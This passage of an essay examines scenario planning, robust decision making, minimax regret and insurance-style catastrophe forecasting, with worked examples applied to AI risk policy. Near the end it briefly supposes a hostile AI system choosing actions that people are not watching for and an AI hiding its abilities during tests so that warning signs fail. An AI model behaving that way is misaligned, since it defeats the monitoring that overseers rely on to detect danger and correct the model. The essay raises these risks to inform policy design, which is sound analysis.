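They tried the procedure on a model of economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One policy, which set strict ten-year pollution targets for both rich and poor countries, looked robust at first. They then had a computer search for its worst failure from 500 random starting points. In the worst future it found, cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the target destroyed those countries' growth. The policy scored −7 per cent on an index of welfare and environmental quality, while a policy with a strict target only in rich countries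 scored 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 points.

Lempert and colleagues revised the policy so that governments would relax the target whenever meeting it cost more than 1 per cent of national income. The new version did much better when economies grew fast and pollution was hard to cut. But in a second search they found a future in which pollution rose unchecked, waves of epidemics followed, and later governments in poor countries cared nothing about health. The revised policy scored −10 per cent there and the best alternative scored −2, so the regret (the gap between the two) was only 8 points, although this world was much worse to live in than the first.

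Regret measures how much a better choice would have helped, rather than how bad the outcome is. In a future where every available policy ends in extinction, each policy has zero regret, so that future has no effect on the choice. This is sensible as long as the list of policies is complete. If the list omits the only policy that would have worked, an avoidable disaster will look unavoidable.

In the kind of scenario planning that Shell made famous, a group identifies a decision, lists the forces that could affect it, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The group then uses the top few to write three or four contrasting stories with memorable names. During the debate about ending apartheid, South Africans who had never read the scenarios could still argue about "Icarus", in which a new majority government takes power on promises it can't keep. Lempert and colleagues credit this method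 with helping people who expect different futures accept that several are possible. But they object that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary, and that the method has no systematic way to compare policies. People also prefer stories that center on one dramatic event, so a group may overlook a danger that builds up slowly.

### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Shell's managers are said to have reacted quickly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s because they had already thought through that scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* has a similar story about the delivery company UPS, which bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001, largely because of a scenario called "Brave New World" about a deregulated global market. Neither story shows that scenarios improve decisions, because nobody knows what the companies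 would have done without them. Companies misled by scenarios also have little reason to publicise it.

Researchers admit that the evidence for the usefulness of scenario planning is thin. Phadnis (2017) points out that Paul Schoemaker, who wrote the three most cited peer-reviewed articles on scenario planning, called this evidence "anecdotal". The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of studies that evaluate scenarios, lists areas that still need more evidence.

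*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* found that using scenarios influences executives' judgments about long-range decisions, but its studies tested only a single use. That influence may not improve decisions, since a persuasive story about a boom that never comes could lead a company into a ruinous purchase. The forecasting tournament offers firmer evidence of a benefit, but it measured forecasts rather than decisions, the gain was small, and Tetlock's earlier exercise on Canada made forecasts worse. Some exercises may also have no effect because organisations reject scenario planning, a response that MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) compares to an immune reaction.

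The evidence on robust decision making comes mostly from RAND, which developed the method. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped a water agency in southern California whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency had expected. This happened mainly when rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change hit imported water harder than expected, all at the same time.

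The agency could cut the 120 failures to about 30 without changing its first steps by checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. It chose a version with more recycling and more water stored for dry years, which failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan.

This is a good example of finding and fixing a weakness, but the improvement from 120 to 25 happened in a computer model. To test whether the method leads to better decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign some agencies to use it, let the others plan as usual, and compare their costs and shortages years later. So far there is reasonable evidence that scenarios change people's minds, but very little that they lead to better results.

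### Three policies and one hazard

Suppose a new technology may carry a serious hazard, and a government has three options. The losses below are invented and include the benefits people miss when they can't use the technology, so heavy restriction leads to a larger loss if the hazard turns out not to be real.

| Policy | Cost if the hazard is unreal | Cost if it is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
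| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Light preparation | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Heavy restriction | 40 | 10 | 40 |

If the hazard is real, the best policy is heavy restriction at a cost of 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 90 and light preparation a regret of 30. If the hazard is not real, doing nothing is best, and heavy restriction has a regret of 40. The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is light preparation, and identifying it doesn't require a probability for the hazard.

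Probabilities lead to the same choice over a wide range. If the hazard has a probability p of being real, the expected costs are:

- Do nothing: 100p
- Light preparation: 3 + 37p
- Heavy restriction: 40 − 30p

Light preparation has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 63p is more than 3, which means p is above about 5 per cent. It has a lower expected loss than heavy restriction when 67p is less than 37, which means p is below about 55 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore agree on light preparation.

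Now suppose the hazard would be a hundred times as destructive, as an extinction scenario might be:

| Policy | Cost if the hazard is unreal | Cost if it is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Light preparation | 3 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Heavy restriction | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |

Light preparation now has the lowest expected cost only if p is between about 0.05 and 1.2 per cent. That range is proportionally wider than before, with an upper end 24 times its lower end instead of 12 times. But it lies among small probabilities, where people disagree most and can't check who is right, so the choice now depends on the disputed odds, which the first table had avoided. Light preparation has the lowest expected cost at the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, 0.38 per cent, but heavy restriction does at the experts' 3 per cent, and doing nothing does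 at an estimate close to zero.

Minimax regret avoids that dispute only by ignoring the odds. It now recommends heavy restriction, and would do so even if the hazard had a one in a million chance of being real. The government would then give up 40 units to prevent an average loss of about a hundredth of a unit, which is close to the problem known as Pascal's mugging. Lempert and colleagues warn that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable but very damaging events, so they treat large regrets as a reason to examine a future more closely rather than as enough to settle the choice.

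### Which futures make the list

Adding a future also changes the recommendation. Suppose that in a third future the technology would have stopped a pandemic. Heavy restriction then costs 8,000, and the other two policies cost the same as when the hazard is unreal. The largest regret of heavy restriction rises from 40 to 8,000, so the recommendation returns to light preparation, whose largest regret is 3,000. Leaving out the future in which the hazard is real would change the recommendation to doing nothing. Whoever chooses the futures can therefore determine the recommendation without stating a probability.

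The most serious objection to the method is that people can't include every future they can imagine, and choosing which to leave out requires judging their odds. Lempert and colleagues define a plausible future as one that no available information can refute, and they prefer to include too many futures rather than too few. By that standard, an alien invasion belongs on the list. People who leave it out do so because they think it too unlikely, even if they never write down a probability.

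Lempert and colleagues made such judgments themselves. Their computer search for the worst failure of the strict pollution targets produced 1,502 futures, and they discarded 837 because the population in 2050 was outside the range they considered plausible. They also call the future with epidemics and callous governments "perverse" and suggest that people using the method might reject it. Rejecting it may be right, but doing so removes the case in which their preferred policy did worst.

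Readers can also easily mistake a count of failures for a probability. Suppose planners test a twelve-week grain reserve against export bans lasting every whole number of weeks from 1 to 20. The reserve fails in 8 of the 20 cases, or 40 per cent. If they extend the range to 40 weeks, it fails in 28 of 40, or 70 per cent. The percentage depends on the range they test, so neither figure is the chance of running out of grain. The water agency's improvement from 120 failures to 25 could be misread in the same way. If the 25 remaining cases were the most likely of the 200, the agency would be much less safe than the count suggests.

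Lempert and colleagues have a partial answer. They leave probabilities until the end, when only a few troublesome futures remain, and then ask how likely those would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. In the first table, these thresholds are 5 and 55 per cent. The government still has to judge whether the odds are above or below a threshold, but everyone can see how that judgment affects the choice of policy.

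A debate in the US Congress shows how this can help. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to continue the programme, and it chose to. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had expected the programme to cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that whether the programme cost or saved money depended mainly on two: how likely a very large attack was, and how much a future Congress would pay to owners without insurance. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that under almost any other assumption the programme would have saved money, because without it taxpayers would have had to compensate more uninsured owners.

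RAND could show that the official estimate depended on an unlikely guess about what a future Congress would do, without predicting what it would do. But the other quantity that mattered was the chance of an attack, and for that RAND started with estimates from a company that sells risk forecasts to insurers, then varied them. There is no estimate of the chance of extinction by AI that most people would accept as a similar starting point.

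### Writers and underwriters

The same insurance programme inspired a proposal for making these probability judgments openly. The American government regularly asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. Insurers are given the amount of explosive and the wind direction, then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

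*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI on a much larger scale. One organisation would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of experienced underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and the damage it would do. The organisation would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write the next story. Carpenter and colleagues think underwriters would find it easier to be sceptical of a story they had no part in writing, and could give a frightening one a very low probability.

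They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each new scenario moves a danger from the third group to the second. In their model, the average yearly loss from a danger is its frequency times the average damage it causes. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios notices only a fraction of the imagined dangers, and so underestimates the loss.

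For example, suppose a danger strikes on average once in 50 years and does $50 billion of damage. The average loss is $1 billion a year. If the analyst notices only 30 per cent of it, they will estimate $0.3 billion, $0.7 billion too low. They will also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. Carpenter and colleagues show that speculation adds less if this analyst would gradually have noticed more dangers anyway.

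This conclusion mostly follows from the assumptions. In the main model, the underwriters may misjudge the damage from a particular story, but their errors average out to zero. If vivid stories instead led them to assume twice the true frequency, their estimate in the example would be $2 billion. That is $1 billion too high, a larger error than the $0.7 billion of the analyst who ignored most of the danger. Carpenter and colleagues consider overanxious underwriters separately and find that one exaggerated story can be enough to make a regulator ban a technology it should have allowed.

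Keeping writers and underwriters apart may not prevent this. The forecasters in Istanbul did not write the story about the invasion of Poland, but it still raised their estimates. Underwriters have more practice with probabilities, but much of it comes from pricing events that happen often enough to learn from claims.

The story's detail also makes its odds hard to estimate. A bomb at that corner in Atlanta, at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday, has almost no chance of happening, so an underwriter has to decide how wide a class of attacks the story stands for, such as all radioactive bombs in American cities. The estimate depends heavily on that decision. If the classes for different stories overlap, some attacks will be counted twice.

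Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Their model treats catastrophes as independent events, although a newly discovered weakness can lead to a series of attacks, and a failed power grid can bring down banks and transport. It assumes that decision-makers care only about the average loss and give no extra weight to avoiding ruin. Writers may also favour dramatic dangers or ones they already understand. If the organisation publishes every story, a hostile AI system could learn which actions people are watching for and choose others, so some stories might have to stay secret.

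The most practical part of the proposal may be its requirement that a useful story include a point at which somebody could have acted differently. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison but still needs access to a laboratory. Security agencies can watch laboratories without knowing whether the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent or much smaller. But they need some idea of the odds to decide how many people to assign to this.

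### Forecasts that depend on what people do

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) applies similar ideas to forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Language models drafted most of the review, while researchers directed the work and checked the facts. It advises governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build their plans around one date. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

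Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if a safety law passes and how likely it is if the law fails.

The answers can mislead, however, because governments tend to pass such laws when things already look dangerous. Suppose the law would halve the risk of a disaster. In 20 of 100 possible futures, the signs are alarming, the risk without the law is 10 per cent, and the law passes in 18 of the 20. In the other 80, the signs are calm, the risk without the law is 1 per cent, and the law passes in 8. Across all the futures in which the law passes, the average risk is 3.6 per cent:

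(18 × 5% + 8 × 0.5%) / 26 = 3.6%

Across those in which it fails, the average is 1.2 per cent:

(2 × 10% + 72 × 1%) / 74 = 1.2%

An accurate forecaster would therefore say a disaster is about three times as likely if the law passes, even though the law halves the risk in every future. To learn what the law would do, an official has to compare the risk with and without it when the signs are the same.

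#### Warning signs

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

A warning sign can make agreement easier. In the first table, suppose the government begins with light preparation and switches to heavy restriction if a sign appears. If the hazard is real, the sign appears in time in 80 per cent of cases, which holds the cost to 20, and in the rest the cost is 40 as before. If the hazard is unreal, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, which costs 43 instead of 3. The average costs are then:

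- Hazard real: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24
- Hazard unreal: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 43 = 7

This plan has the lowest expected loss if the chance that the hazard is real is between 20 and 70 per cent, and light preparation without the sign does if the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent. Both plans begin with light preparation, so people whose estimates range from 5 to 70 per cent can agree on the first step and argue later about when to switch.

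The plan fails if the sign comes too late. It then costs 40 whenever the hazard is real, the same as light preparation alone, and the government still pays for the false alarms. A catastrophe that developed within weeks, or an AI system that hid its abilities during tests, might give no useful warning.

Governments may also ignore a sign when it appears. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and quickly mastered tests that were meant to challenge them for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore caution against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They prefer regular reviews based on the signs.

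That advice is sensible, but a government that promises only to review the evidence can keep reviewing it without ever acting. The water agency made a firmer commitment to measure one gap every five years and take corrective action if it passed a set size. AI offers few measurements that simple, and companies hold most of the data that would show how much of their research AI is doing. Anyone who proposes a threshold also needs to say who will take the measurements and how they will get access to the data.

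Which signs to act on depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on pre-release tests of what a system can do, and would base support for workers on what is happening to jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and a new kind of unemployment insurance take time to create, so governments would have to build them before the job losses arrive.

### Policies for low and high risk

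Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One example is better protection for hospital computers, which criminals already attack. Suppose such a measure has a net benefit of 1 unit if the hazard in the first table is unreal, and reduces the harm from 100 to 60 if it is real. The measure is better than doing nothing in both cases, so people can support it whatever they think of the odds.

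But a policy can pass this test and still do far too little if the danger is real. In the example, the hospital measure leaves a cost of 60, while heavy restriction would have reduced it to 10. A policy meant to fit every estimate should also be adequate if the risk is high. The hospital measure has a lower expected cost than light preparation only if the probability of the hazard is below about 17 per cent. If a real hazard would be a hundred times as costly, as in the second table, that limit falls to 0.2 per cent.

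Sarma and colleagues consider the risks of both preparing too little and taking excessive or badly designed precautions. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, people may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will still have gained trained staff and better ways to test AI. But badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors and discourage research whose benefits nobody will be able to measure. They also warn that people can defend almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

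Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timetable, such as hiring technical experts, testing AI systems independently and tracking what they can do. These measures resemble light preparation, and they would also help a government notice that it needs to do more. But some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of these preparations might not be ready by then. So they advise governments to begin at once and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly.
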